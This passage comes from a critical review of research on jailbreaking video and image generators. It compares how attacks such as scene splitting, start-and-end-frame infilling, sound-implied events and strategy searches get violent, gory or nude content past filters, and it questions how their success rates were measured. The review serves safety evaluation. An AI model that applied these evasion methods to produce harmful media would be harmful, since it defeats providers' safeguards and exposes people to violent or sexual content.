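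The ranking improved results only modestly. Across all six categories, TempQ-Jail succeeded for 65.4% of requests within ten tries, compared with 61.4% for DACA. The ten-try limit also excludes the 450 earlier examples used to train the ranking network. Spread over 70 requests, these add more than six tries per request, about as many as the 6.3 that TempQ-Jail needed on average. They would add fewer tries per request for an attacker with thousands of requests. The clips were only about two seconds long, and nothing checked them before they reached the attacker, so a commercial service could give quite different results.

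### Are video systems weaker than image systems?

The high rates for some video generators make it tempting to conclude that video systems are easier to attack. The published figures don't support that conclusion, because they measure different things. These four violence results show the problem:

| Test | Output | Rate | What the rate counts | Judge | Safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
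| PLA on DALL·E 3 | Image | 52% | Prompts with a success in four tries | Six people | The service's own |
| RPG-RT against GuardT2I | Image | 47% | All generations | Q16 | Added text filter |
| T2V-OptJail on Kling | Video | 40% | Final prompts, after a search | Human assessors | The service's own |
| TempQ-Jail on CogVideoX-5B | Video | 57% | Requests with a lasting success in five tries | The study's authors | Added text filter |

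The number of tries per prompt can by itself change whether image or video generators appear easier to attack. In nudity tests by Cao and colleagues, MMA-Diffusion succeeded in 14.9% of generations against one of Stable Diffusion's filters, but it succeeded at least once in 30 tries for 89.5% of prompts. Comparing the first figure with a video study's best-of-ten rate would make video generators look easier to attack, while using the second might make them look harder.

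Results can differ widely between two image studies of the same generator. PLA's success rate for violence on DALL·E 3 was 52%, while the image attack by Kharlapenko and colleagues reached about 10% before correction for false alarms. The attacks, prompts and judges differed, and the service may have changed. If these differences can produce a fivefold gap between two image studies, a similar gap between an image study and a video study is not evidence about video itself.

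The judge's task also differs between images and video. Counting a clip as unsafe if any frame is unsafe tends to raise the share of videos judged unsafe, while requiring the harm to last tends to lower it.

None of these studies ran the same violent prompts through an image generator and a video generator with matching filters, judges and numbers of tries. The RPG-RT paper comes closest because it applies one attack to both, but its video test covers only nudity on one generator, Open-Sora. Its success rates for nudity on nineteen image systems range from 14% to 98%, depending on the defence. The 67% rate on Open-Sora is well within that range, so it doesn't suggest that video generators are easier or harder to attack.

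A fair test would put the same text filter in front of both generators and allow each prompt the same number of tries. The judge could score every clip twice, once as a whole and once from a single random frame. If the single frames were violent about as often as the image generator's outputs, but the whole clips were violent more often, the extra risk would come from the length and movement of video rather than a weaker filter or a more compliant model.

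## How do attacks made for video produce violent clips?

Attacks made for video mostly leave the violent act out of the prompt, or break it into pieces, and rely on the generator to supply it. A video generator has to make each moment lead to the next, so it tends to fill in events that a prompt only implies. The papers introducing these attacks report that they produce violent clips more often than plain prompts do, but there is much less evidence about why they work.

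SceneSplit, from *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), spreads a harmful story over several scenes. The attack in *Two Frames Matter* (Chen and colleagues) gives the generator only a beginning and an end. BSB, from *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), does the same but searches for the best pair of descriptions. The attack in *SPARK* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests the event through its surroundings, including sounds. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, called this attack VEIL.

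All four teams assume a "black-box" attacker, who has only a paying customer's access. The attacker submits text and sees either a clip or a refusal, but can't inspect the model or its filters. A separate language model writes the prompts. All the test prompts come from *T2VSafetyBench*, with 50 per category in the sets of 700 and 20 per category in the set of 220.

| Attack | Services tested | Test prompts | Clips generated per prompt | Judge |
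| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SceneSplit | Luma Ray2, Hailuo, Google's Veo 2, Kling 1.0, Sora 2 | 220 | up to 15 | GPT-4o |
| Two Frames Matter | Pixverse V5, Hailuo 02, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.0 Pro | 700 | 1 | GPT-4o |
| SPARK | the same four | 700 | 5 to 6 on average | GPT-4 |
| BSB | Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance, Kling 1 | 700 | 2.5 on average (on Veo 3.1) | GPT-5 |

### Spreading the story over several scenes

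SceneSplit has a language model divide the harmful request into a series of short scenes and word each one mildly. The language model then rewrites one scene and tries again, making it vaguer if the service refused the prompt or more explicit if the clip was harmless. When an attempt succeeds, SceneSplit stores a summary of the approach to use on similar requests.

Lee and colleagues argue that each scene alone fits a wide range of clips, most of them harmless, while relatively few clips fit all the scenes at once, and many of those are harmful. They tested this on five prompts of three scenes each, generating three clips per prompt for every combination of scenes, or 15 clips per combination. One or two of the 15 were unsafe with a single scene, four or five with two scenes, and 11 with all three. The clips also became more alike as scenes were added, judging by how closely their captions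 matched.

The theory predicts this pattern, but five prompts are very few, and Lee and colleagues don't say how they chose them. If they picked prompts that had already succeeded, the complete versions were bound to do well.

The claim that each scene is harmless is also doubtful. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the original gore prompts an average harm score of 0.61, the split versions 0.35, and the individual scenes 0.11. But a low average can hide one harmful scene. In a prompt with five scenes, one could score 0.55 and the other four zero, and some of the published examples do contain a scene that is gruesome by itself. A filter that scored each scene separately and acted on the highest score might catch prompts like these.

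The violence and gore results look dramatic. Each figure is based on 20 prompts.

| System | Violence: plain | Violence: SceneSplit | Gore: plain | Gore: SceneSplit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luma Ray2 | 25% | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Hailuo | 35% | 100% | 25% | 80% |
| Veo 2 | 30% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Kling 1.0 | 60% | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Sora 2 | 30% | 95% | 5% | 55% |
| LTX-Video (open, no filter) | 30% | 80% | 55% | 90% |

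SceneSplit got up to 15 tries per prompt, though, and the plain prompts apparently got one. The plain prompts' averages for Veo 2 and Hailuo are the same in a comparison that allowed only one try. In that comparison, which covered all 220 prompts, splitting raised the success rate from 33% to 43% on Veo 2 and from 41% to 56% on Hailuo. With all its tries, SceneSplit reached 78% and 84%, so most of its advantage comes from the tries after the first.

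The one-try test shows that dividing the request into scenes matters more than softening its wording. Milder wording alone left the rate about the same, at 30% on Veo 2 and 43% on Hailuo. Dividing the request into scenes without the milder wording raised the rate to 38% and 54%. The gain on Veo 2 could be chance, but the one on Hailuo probably isn't.

Revising a scene in response to the last result evidently makes the attack more successful than simply repeating it. On Veo 2, five tries in which the language model made such revisions succeeded for 61% of prompts. Five tries with a newly written split each time succeeded for 46%, barely more than one try.

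Some of that feedback comes from the same kind of score that decides whether the attack has succeeded, so the search may partly be optimizing for what GPT-4o flags. Each extra try also gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless clip by mistake. The four additional splits in the test above added under four percentage points, which suggests that random false alarms affected no more than about 2% of clips. Even at 2%, a prompt that never produces a harmful clip would have a 26% chance of counting as a success after 15 tries (1 − 0.98^15).

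LTX-Video, in the last row of the table, has no filter to evade, yet SceneSplit raised its violence rate from 30% to 80%, about the same gain as on the commercial services. Describing a clip scene by scene therefore seems to help the generator produce footage that the judge counts as violent, apart from any effect on filters. Here too, an unknown part of the gain comes from the extra tries, and in one held-out test, scene splitting did not beat plain prompts.

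### Leaving out the middle

Suppose a prompt describes a vase on a shelf at the start of a clip and broken pieces on the floor at the end. It doesn't mention a fall, but the generator will probably show one, because it has learned what usually happens between two such moments. Chen and colleagues call this trajectory infilling. In simplified form, their account is

P(forbidden clip | start, end) = Σ P(middle | start, end)

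where the sum runs over all the middles that would break the rules. If a provider banned footage of things breaking, and the generator showed the vase falling by itself with probability 0.6 and someone knocking it over with probability 0.3, the chance of a forbidden clip would be 0.9. The prompt filter would have read only about a vase and some pieces.

Their attack has two steps. A language model first reduces the request to a description of the opening and closing moments, then replaces openly sensitive words in what remains. The results for violence and gore, with 50 prompts behind each figure, were:

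| Service | Violence: plain | Violence: Two Frames Matter | Gore: plain | Gore: Two Frames Matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixverse | 50% | 64% | 24% | 60% |
| Hailuo | 68% | 84% | 42% | 74% |
| Kling | 70% | 80% | 74% | 96% |
| Seedance | 68% | 76% | 36% | 66% |

The gains on violence (8 to 16 points) are much smaller than the gains on gore (22 to 36 points). Plain requests for violence had already worked at least half the time.

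To find out which step matters, Chen and colleagues removed each in turn and tested 25 prompts per category. Averaged over all 14 categories and the four services, the full attack succeeded for 52% of prompts. Without the milder wording it succeeded for 21%, and without the reduction to a start and an end for 15%. Both rates are lower than the average for plain prompts in the main test, about 33%. So each step seems to lower the success rate when used alone, while the two together raise it substantially. This is possible but odd, and Chen and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for it.

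The testers say that the milder wording helps prompts get past the prompt filter. But in their own survey of safeguards, they found no prompt filter on Hailuo, and removing the milder wording there still cut the success rate from 60% to 24%. Either Hailuo has a filter that the testers failed to detect, or the wording helps in some other way.

When Chen and colleagues added a description of the middle, the average success rate fell from 52% to 31.5%. This could be because leaving the middle undescribed produces the harm, or because describing it gives a filter more to flag.

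BSB likewise describes the moments before and after the harmful event. Peng and colleagues add a way to find good pairs of start and end descriptions without generating many videos. The program keeps a branching set of candidate pairs and uses a language model to predict what would happen between each start and end. It then scores the prediction for harmfulness and closeness to the original request, and discards pairs that a text filter would block. It generates clips from only the most promising pairs and uses the results to choose where to search next.

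On Veo 3.1, Peng and colleagues removed one part at a time. Plain prompts succeeded 39.2% of the time on the same service.

| Version of BSB | Success, all 14 categories | Clips generated per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 69.6% | 2.46 |
| Without the start and end descriptions | 45.2% | 2.97 |
| Without the branching search | 52.7% | 3.31 |
| Without checking clips along the way | 60.4% | 5.28 |

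The start and end descriptions contribute most, since without them the rest of the method beats plain prompts by only six points. Checking a few clips during the search lowers the cost. Without these checks, the search settled on pairs that looked good as text but made poor videos, and it needed more than twice as many clips. At Cloudflare's price of 60 cents for five seconds, 2.46 clips would cost about $1.50.

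Both teams attribute the attacks' success to continuity, but leaving out the violent event also removes the most incriminating words from the text that the filter reads. Success requires both getting past the filter and making the generator invent the missing middle, and their experiments don't show how much each effect contributes. Running the same versions on an open model with no filters would help, because any remaining gain would have to come from the generator.

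If the theory is right, the first and last frames of a clip should be harmless and the middle ones harmful. The two teams also don't report how often this happened. A clip whose last frame already showed an injury would count as a success for either attack, even though the generator had not filled in the harm between two harmless frames.

BSB's results on sequential actions, the benchmark's category for harm that develops step by step, don't fit the theory well either, since an attack based on continuity should do especially well there. BSB averaged 66% over four services, slightly below the 69.5% that Peng and colleagues measured for SceneSplit, and trailed SceneSplit by 14 points on Sora 2. Its largest lead over SceneSplit was in pornography on Veo 3.1, at 90% against 38%. Perhaps a sequence of actions is easier to obtain by spelling out the steps, as SceneSplit does. But in the test by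 Chen and colleagues, removing the start and end step cut success on sequential actions from 63% to 21%, which fits the theory.

Leaving the middle of a clip out of the prompt can help the prompt get past a text filter, but it would not obviously help the finished video pass a check. Chen and colleagues count a clip as unsafe if a single frame is unsafe, so the violence they report is visible in stills, unlike harm that depends on the order of the frames. All four services they attacked appeared to have output filters, which either missed the violence or were set to allow it. *TempJail* (2026), a study of attacks that start from an uploaded picture, criticises earlier attacks because most of them produce harmful static content in only a few frames.

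### Implying an event by its sound

If a prompt mentions the sound of shattering glass, a video generator may well show a window breaking. Ying and colleagues argue that generators learn such links from their training data and that an attacker can use them to request an event by describing its effects. Their prompts combine a neutral scene, a sound and a visual style. A search changes one of these parts at a time. Before generating a clip, the attack uses a language model to screen out wording that seems likely to trigger a filter.

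They express the idea as a product:

p(harmful clip | prompt) ∝ p(harmful clip | sound) × p(harmful clip | style) × p(harmful clip | scene)

Multiplying the factors in this form assumes that the three parts act independently. Ying and colleagues incorrectly say that the formula follows approximately from the chain rule of probability, which would make each factor depend on the others. No experiment in the paper measures the separate factors, so the formula is best read as a sketch of the idea.

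On the four services that Chen and colleagues also tested, SPARK's success rates ranged from 66% to 88% for violence and from 64% to 94% for gore. When Ying and colleagues removed the sound from prompts for Hailuo, success on violence fell from 53% to 20%. Removing the style cut success on gore from 80% to 40%, and removing the neutral scene cut success to zero in nine of the 14 categories.

These tests used only 15 prompts per category, and removing the sound reduced the successes for violence from eight to three. Rates based on so few prompts are unstable. The full attack's success rate for violence on Hailuo was 82% with 50 prompts and 80% in another test with 15, but only 53% in the test of the three parts. The difference between 80% and 53% is four prompts out of 15, nearly as many as the five successes lost by removing the sound.

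Even a larger test of this kind wouldn't show that sound has a special role. The sound is the part of the prompt that most directly implies the violent event, so removing it removes most of the request. A fairer test would replace the sound with an equally strong visual hint. If the hint worked just as well, the weakness would be the generator's tendency to complete an implied event, which the start and end attacks also exploit.

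Better evidence supports the claim that the prompts avoid obvious words. When Ying and colleagues screened Hailuo's prompts against a strict list of forbidden words, plain requests for violence fell from ten successes in 15 to one, while SPARK fell from 12 to 11. GPT-4 did much better as a filter that checked the whole prompt, though the VEIL version of the attack still produced violence on Hailuo for 33% of prompts. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the requests from their text, so the wording wasn't as innocent as the theory suggests.

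Chen and colleagues report that their attack beats VEIL on all four services, averaging 45% to 60% across all categories against VEIL's 44% to 48%. Ying and colleagues report averages of 52% to 60% for the renamed attack, which equal or exceed those of Two Frames Matter on all four services. Zonghao Ying and Moyang Chen are the first two people listed on both papers, and the results for plain prompts and older attacks are almost identical in the two. Newly generated clips would be unlikely to match so closely, so one paper probably reused measurements from the other. The lower figures for VEIL may belong to its first version. The two papers don't establish which attack is stronger.

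### Three attacks on the same four services

Peng and colleagues provide the widest comparison of attacks on the same services. They ran SceneSplit, BSB, the older image attack DACA and the benchmark's prompts on Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance and Kling 1. On violence and gore, DACA scored between 16% and 32%, lower than the benchmark's prompts on all four services. The rest of the results are below, with public figures added for contrast.

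| Service | Category | Benchmark's prompts | SceneSplit | BSB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veo 3.1 | Violence | 60% | 82% | 96% |
| | Gore | 55% | 74% | 92% |
| | Public figures | 5% | 12% | 24% |
| Sora 2 | Violence | 34% | 72% | 86% |
| | Gore | 30% | 64% | 84% |
| | Public figures | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Seedance | Violence | 52% | 68% | 74% |
| | Gore | 58% | 84% | 94% |
| | Public figures | 10% | 8% | 36% |
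| Kling 1 | Violence | 62% | 72% | 74% |
| | Gore | 64% | 76% | 82% |
| | Public figures | 8% | 14% | 34% |

BSB had the highest rate in every row, but with 50 prompts per category, its lead over SceneSplit on violence is only seven prompts on each of Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, three on Seedance and one on Kling. The gaps between either attack and the benchmark's unaltered prompts are mostly larger and much less likely to be due to chance. On Sora 2, for instance, 17 violence prompts succeeded unaltered and 43 succeeded with BSB.

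Part of those gaps must come from unequal numbers of tries. SceneSplit and BSB revise their prompts after seeing clips, and Peng and colleagues don't say how many tries the benchmark's prompts got. If each got one try, and every try at a violence prompt had an independent 34% chance of success on Sora 2, three tries would have succeeded for 71% of prompts and five for 87%, almost matching the rates for SceneSplit and BSB. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so repetition would help less than this, as it did when Lee and colleagues kept generating new splits. The comparison still needs a column for plain prompts given as many tries as the attacks had.

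Three figures for the benchmark's prompts on Veo 3.1 are also inconsistent with generating one clip for each of 50 prompts, which would make every percentage an even number. Peng and colleagues report 55% for gore, 5% for public figures and 41% for borderline pornography. They may have generated more than one clip per prompt or used a different number of prompts in those cases. The paper also cites a report on Open-Sora 2.0, an open model unconnected with OpenAI, as its source for Sora 2, which is probably only a mistake in the references.

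SceneSplit did worse in Peng and colleagues' tests than in the original paper by Lee and colleagues. For violence, Lee and colleagues reported success rates of 95% on Sora 2 and 100% on Kling, while Peng and colleagues measured 72% on both. The overall averages also differ, partly because Lee and colleagues left out three categories, including public figures and copyright, where success rates tend to be low. Across the 11 categories that both teams tested, SceneSplit averaged 69% on Sora 2 and 79% on Kling in Lee and colleagues' tests, compared with 61% and 66% in Peng and colleagues' tests.

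The teams used different prompts and judges, and the services may have changed between the tests. Researchers also often put less effort into tuning a rival's method than their own. Every BSB figure comes from BSB's own team, so readers can reasonably expect an outside team to get somewhat lower rates.

Peng and colleagues don't compare BSB with the attacks most like it. They leave out Two Frames Matter, which also relies on a start and an end, so it is unclear how much their search adds to that simpler method. They also leave out T2V-OptJail, although its first author worked on BSB too.

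### Why violence succeeds more often than public figures

BSB succeeded for 74% to 96% of violence prompts but only 16% to 36% of prompts for public figures. Peng and colleagues found this gap with every method they tried, including unaltered prompts. They conjecture that a generator can satisfy a request for violence with any plausible attack on anyone, whereas a request for a politician fails unless the face is recognisable. Success rates were similarly low for copyright prompts, where a logo or character has to look right.

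Peng and colleagues can't confirm this from their results, because they report only the final success rate. A low rate could also mean that services refuse prompts about famous people more often. The number of refusals in each category would help settle the question.

Lee and colleagues describe a related weakness of SceneSplit. Splitting and rewording a request tends to lose the details that identify a person, so the clip shows someone who only vaguely resembles the target. This loss of detail may limit attacks that rewrite the prompt, but it can't explain why unaltered prompts do even worse.

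The first version of the SPARK paper has better evidence because it includes tests on Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo, which have no filters. The ranges below cover those three models and the four commercial services.

| Category | Open models: plain | Open models: VEIL | Services: plain | Services: SPARK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pornography | 98–100% | 100% | 14–32% | 82–94% |
| Gore | 98–100% | 100% | 24–92% | 64–94% |
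| Violence | 48–68% | 56–72% | 50–70% | 66–88% |
| Public figures | 4–8% | 8–12% | 6–10% | 20–28% |

Plain prompts for public figures succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time on models that don't refuse any prompts. The low rates on those models must come from the generator or the judge, which supports the conjecture. The judge could plausibly be the cause, since an automated model may fail to recognise a face or refuse to identify it. Filters could still contribute on the commercial services, but the rates there were no lower than on the open models, so filters aren't needed to explain the results.

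For pornography, the pattern is almost the reverse. The open models produced it nearly every time, while the services blocked most plain requests. SPARK succeeded on most of the requests they had blocked, so its gain plausibly comes from evading filters. Gore looks similar on Pixverse, Hailuo and Seedance. On Kling, however, plain prompts for gore already succeeded 92% of the time according to Ying and colleagues, or 74% according to Chen and colleagues.

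Plain prompts for violence produced violent clips about as often on the commercial services as on the open models. The commercial models may be better at generating fights, in which case their filters could be blocking more than this comparison shows. But plain prompts still produced violence at least half the time on all four services. A high violence rate on these services is therefore weaker evidence that an attack works than a high pornography rate is, because plain prompts already produced so much of the violence.

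## Do attacks need seed prompts, and do their results survive a new random seed?

The word "seed" has two meanings here. A seed prompt is a starting prompt, usually written by a person, which an attack rewrites or recombines. A random seed is the number that fixes the starting noise of a generation. Either can make an attack look more effective than it is. If the seed prompts already produced violent clips, the rewriting may have added little. If the attacker tried many prompts and kept the one whose clip happened to be violent, the same prompt may produce a harmless clip with a new random seed.

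In tests on image generators, trained attackers without seed prompts failed to get past a strict filter. In a test on two video generators, removing the seed prompts made almost no difference, but neither generator had a filter. One prompt search seemed to be four times as successful as plain prompts, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers generated new clips with new random seeds.

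### Why starting without seed prompts is harder

Suppose an attacker has 100 seed prompts and 40 of them already produce violent clips. If an attack rewrites those prompts and succeeds with 45, the rewriting raised the success rate by five percentage points. Readers can work this out only if the researchers also tested the original prompts with the same number of tries.

Without seed prompts, the attacker has only a description of the forbidden content and must find wording that passes the filter and still makes the generator show it. This is closer to the problem a provider faces after blocking the prompts it knows about. According to Kharlapenko and colleagues, companies have often already patched their image services against human-written prompts that used to work.

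An attacker that learns from its successes needs some to start with. If one prompt in a thousand works, a first batch of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no successes (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Good seed prompts solve this problem, and without them the attacker may never get started. The problem is worse for video, because a thousand five-second clips at 60 cents each would cost $600 and yield one success on average.

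### Image attackers without their seed prompts

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this with FGPI, a 2025 image attack that collects prompts which seem to have worked and trains a language model on them. They put OpenAI's moderation tool around an open image generator and varied only the score at which the tool blocked an image. They chose nudity as the forbidden content because people agree more on what counts as nudity than on what counts as violence.

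Under the lenient setting, 2.5% of the images an untrained language model elicited without seed prompts were forbidden. Training raised this to 8.3%, provided a reliable judge chose the training examples. The trained model scored 0% under the strict setting. Training it against the strict setting from the start also gave 0%, because it found almost nothing to learn from.

The test used 75 prompts with five rewrites of each, or about 375 images. Zero successes in 375 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%, so the strict filter cut the attacker's success by a factor of ten or more but may not have stopped it completely. The drop from 8.3% to 0% doesn't by itself show that FGPI needs seed prompts, since the attacker had none in either case. Better evidence comes from the runs where the team did supply seed prompts. A few forbidden pictures then got past the strict filter, most of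 them because of the seed prompts themselves rather than anything the attacker had learned.

RPG-RT, the trained attacker that earlier did well on nudity with the video generator Open-Sora, also depended on its seed prompts. On DALL·E 3, it succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts according to its usual detector, but a stricter judge accepted only 3 of 990 images (0.3%). Training with the stricter judge raised this to 1.7%. The attack never succeeded when simpler seed prompts, whether more or less explicit, replaced the originals.

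RPG-RT's successful prompts were mostly fragments of the human-written seeds, repeated or lightly recombined. The team measured the similarity of prompts from the same starting point, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. RPG-RT's prompts averaged 0.81, while those from RISE, the team's own attack, averaged 0.54. Part of that difference arises because RISE starts from a one-sentence scenario, which leaves more room for variation than a finished prompt does.

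All of these results come from one team's reproductions of competing attacks. FGPI's developers had released no usable code, so Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, and they say they can't guarantee its original performance. Some older attacks did reproduce well. SneakyPrompt, for example, matched its published 100% on Safe Latent Diffusion, an open image model with built-in safety measures, but scored 0% on DALL·E 3 when people checked the images. At least in that case, a faulty reproduction can't explain the failure.

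### Searching for strategies instead of prompts

RISE begins with a written definition of the violation and three to five scenarios, each saying who is in the picture, what they are doing and where. The scenarios describe content and don't have to be known to get past any safeguard. A language model then writes a strategy, a set of general instructions for turning any scenario into a prompt. It follows the strategy to write some prompts, the image service returns pictures or refusals, and a judge scores the results. The program keeps the more successful strategies, has the language model revise them based on what worked, and repeats the process.

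Nearly all prompts fail against a strict service, so the average result is a poor measure of a strategy. RISE therefore ranks each strategy by its best few prompts. Several groups of strategies develop side by side and occasionally exchange members, which keeps them from all converging on the same idea. In a second stage, the team freezes the best strategies and applies them to new scenarios.

The second stage produced human-confirmed nudity for 13.3% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2, with three images per prompt. The corrected rates for graphic violence given earlier, from 5.4% to 20.9%, come from the same method. They are direct evidence that an attacker can get violent images from current services without starting from prompts that already work. But the team did not test attacks with seed prompts on violence, so it is unknown how much those prompts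 would have helped.

RISE isn't entirely seed-free if that means working only from a description of the forbidden content. In smaller runs on the team's own test system, RISE succeeded for 2.87% of prompts with the scenarios and 0.20% with only the written definition. One-sentence scenarios are much easier to get than prompts that defeat a filter, but the attack evidently needs something concrete to start from. The strategies matter too, since success fell several-fold when the team applied the same search directly to prompts.

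DREAM, a 2025 attack on image generators, also moves away from editing one prompt at a time. It learns a distribution of prompts, from which an attacker can draw as many as needed. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't retrain DREAM, but submitted 2,048 prompts released by its developers to newer services. According to the automated judge, 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3 and none worked on GPT-Image-2. This shows that a fixed set of prompts can age badly or transfer poorly to other systems, but it is little evidence of how DREAM would perform if trained against GPT-Image-2.

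Other attacks start from harmless prompts and gradually make them more harmful. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called ADVPIE and compares it with older methods that also started from harmless prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open image generator, the older attack FLIRT succeeded in 50% of cases according to one judge, 43% according to a second and 1.3% according to a third. Whether FLIRT can work without a harmful starting prompt therefore depends on which judge is right.

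### A seed-free test on two video generators

In *TEAR*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, He, Hou and colleagues (2025) report a seed-free video test that includes violence. Their attack trains a language model to rewrite a harmful request so that the harm comes from a series of events rather than from any one description. During training, the model gets a higher score if a text classifier labels the prompt harmless, if the clip still matches the original request and if the movement in the clip is coherent. A second model then analyzes each clip and revises the prompt, for several rounds if necessary.

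The main test used 390 seed prompts, 65 in each of six categories, with GPT-4o as the judge. TEAR succeeded for 82.3% of them on HunyuanVideo and 80.5% on Wan 2.2. The test compared TEAR with two image attacks adapted to video, FLIRT and ART, and two sets of ready-made prompts, but with no attack originally designed for video. FLIRT had the next-best results, at 57.2% and 56.4%.

He and colleagues then repeated the test in what they call a seed-free setting. The table gives the number of violent clips. They don't state how many prompts they used in the second test, but their percentages imply 390 again, which would include 65 for violence if the prompts were split equally among the categories.

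| Attack | HunyuanVideo: with seed prompts | HunyuanVideo: seed-free | Wan 2.2: with seed prompts | Wan 2.2: seed-free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *T2VSafetyBench* prompts | 37 | – | 35 | – |
| ART | 43 | 44 | 42 | 40 |
| FLIRT | 47 | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| TEAR | 61 | 60 | 57 | 62 |

Removing the seed prompts barely changed TEAR's results. Without them, it produced violent videos for 92% of prompts on HunyuanVideo and 95% on Wan 2.2, if 65 is the right denominator. This looks like the opposite of the image results, where attackers collapsed without seed prompts.

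The most likely reason is that HunyuanVideo and Wan have no filter of their own, so an attacker who describes violence in almost any words has a fair chance of getting it. The benchmark's prompts already succeeded more than half the time. Kharlapenko and colleagues also saw seed-free successes under their lenient setting and lost them under the strict one. They tried ART against the strict setting, testing for nudity, and found no success that a person would confirm. The same attack scored above 60% in the table, but that score was for violence, so the two results aren't directly comparable. In tests of three commercial services, Veo 3.1, Hailuo 2.3 and Luma's Ray 2, He and colleagues report success rates of about 85% or more for violence, but those tests used seed prompts.

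It is also unclear how seed-free the test was. The main paper doesn't define the term. TEAR's prompt writer was trained on pairs of seed prompts and rewrites, so it had seen many seed prompts even if it received none during the test. According to Ma and colleagues in the ADVPIE paper, FLIRT depends on openly harmful starting prompts, so a seed-free version of it must have started from something else.

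Some seed prompts in TEAR's main test may already have been attacks. Most came from *T2VSafetyBench*, which includes some adversarial prompts. Chen and colleagues filtered the benchmark's prompts for this reason before testing their own attack, but the TEAR paper doesn't mention any such filtering.

Nor does the 25-point lead over FLIRT show that the trained prompt writer is much better. Before any revision, TEAR's prompts succeeded between 57% and 71% of the time, depending on the system. The revisions account for much of the rest, and each round requires a new clip. If every clip had an independent 57% chance of success, a second try with the same prompt would bring the total to 82%:

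1 − (1 − 0.57)² ≈ 0.82

Real clips from one prompt aren't independent, and the second model's revisions probably help. To measure how much, the team would have to compare them with simply generating another clip.

### How a lucky random seed inflates a result

An attacker who revises a prompt until it produces a violent clip doesn't know whether the last revision helped or the random seed was lucky. Cao and colleagues, who ran the frame-order experiments, found this problem in their own work.

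One search looked for prompts whose clips were harmful when watched in order but passed a checker that examined each frame separately. For each harmful request, a language model proposed up to 13 prompts, the generator LTX-Video made one clip from each, and the program kept the prompt with the best clip. The first version also used that clip as the test result. The search succeeded for 46.7% of 60 requests, compared with 11.7% for plain prompts.

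The team then changed the search to score each prompt on two random seeds, and tested the winning prompt on four random seeds that the search had never used. Across 123 requests, 7.5% of the new clips succeeded, compared with 5.3% for plain prompts.

Luck alone can produce a gap of this size. Suppose every prompt has a 7.5% chance of producing a successful clip, and the attacker tries K prompts, generates one clip from each, and reports the best. The earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − p)^K, gives 1 − 0.925^6 ≈ 0.37 for six prompts. The attacker therefore reports a success 37% of the time, even though no prompt is better than the others. The table also includes a kind of request that succeeds more often, in 30% of clips.

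| Prompts tried | Reported success if p = 7.5% | Reported success if p = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 14% | 51% |
| 6 | 37% | 88% |
| 13 | 64% | 99% |

The search tried 13 prompts per request and reported a 46.7% success rate, below the 64% in the table. One reason is that some requests are harder than others. In the later test, 16.3% of the search's clips succeeded for sequential actions, but only 1.1% for contextual harm. At those rates, 13 tries would succeed for about 90% of sequential-action requests and 13% of contextual-harm requests. With the later test's mix of requests, the average would be 46%, nearly the same as the search's reported rate.

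The search's fall from 46.7% to 7.5% overstates the effect of reusing random seeds, because the two figures come from different runs with different numbers of requests. Plain prompts also fell, from 11.7% to 5.3%. Nobody had selected those prompts by their clips, so their drop must come from the choice of requests or from chance. Comparing the search with plain prompts within each run is a better measure. The search did four times as well in the first run and 1.4 times as well in the second.

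The first result, 46.7%, is still the relevant kind of figure for someone who wants one harmful clip and is willing to make 13 to get it. But plain prompts should then get 13 tries too, and at 5.3% per clip, the formula gives them a success rate of up to 51%. The mistake was to compare the best of 13 clips with a single clip and credit the difference to better wording.

Published attacks vary in how exposed they are to this problem. The attack by Chen and colleagues writes one prompt and generates one clip from it, so it can't select a lucky clip. RISE generates three images per prompt but counts every prompt it tried, including failures. Attacks are most exposed if they stop at their first success, or if they choose a prompt based on its clips and then report those same clips. Cao and colleagues class T2V-OptJail among the attacks at risk, but they didn't rerun it. T2V-OptJail also averages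 over several rewordings of each prompt, which should remove some of the luck.

The main TEAR paper describes no retest of the finished prompts under new random seeds, but it includes a test that partly serves the same purpose. He and colleagues took prompts developed on one system and submitted them to the other four, where any lucky starting noise would be gone. The success rate averaged 76.4% over the 20 combinations, which would be unlikely if the attack worked mainly by luck. However, the paper doesn't specify whether they transferred all the prompts or only the successful ones. If they transferred only the successful ones, the rate for the full set would be nearer 63% (0.823 × 0.764). The paper also gives no rate for plain prompts on the commercial services.

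### Four ways of asking, tested on new random seeds

Cao and colleagues used their four new random seeds to compare plain prompts with three ways of rewriting them: a single paraphrase by a language model, a division of the request into scenes as in SceneSplit, and the search. They tested every strategy on the same requests and with the same number of clips. They counted a clip as a success only if its eight sampled frames passed the checker and the judge found the whole clip harmful.

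| Strategy | Share of all clips | Requests with at least one success in four tries | The same, sequential actions only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 5.3% | 13.8% | 32.7% |
| Paraphrase | 3.9% | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Scene splitting | 5.1% | 16.3% | 38.5% |
| Search | 7.5% | 21.1% | 44.2% |

The search did best in every column, but the differences could be due to chance. All four strategies used the same requests, so the team could compare any two by looking only at the requests where their results differed. The search and plain prompts both succeeded on 8 requests and both failed on 88. The search alone succeeded on 18, and plain prompts alone on 9. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). The search's leads over paraphrasing and scene splitting were no clearer.

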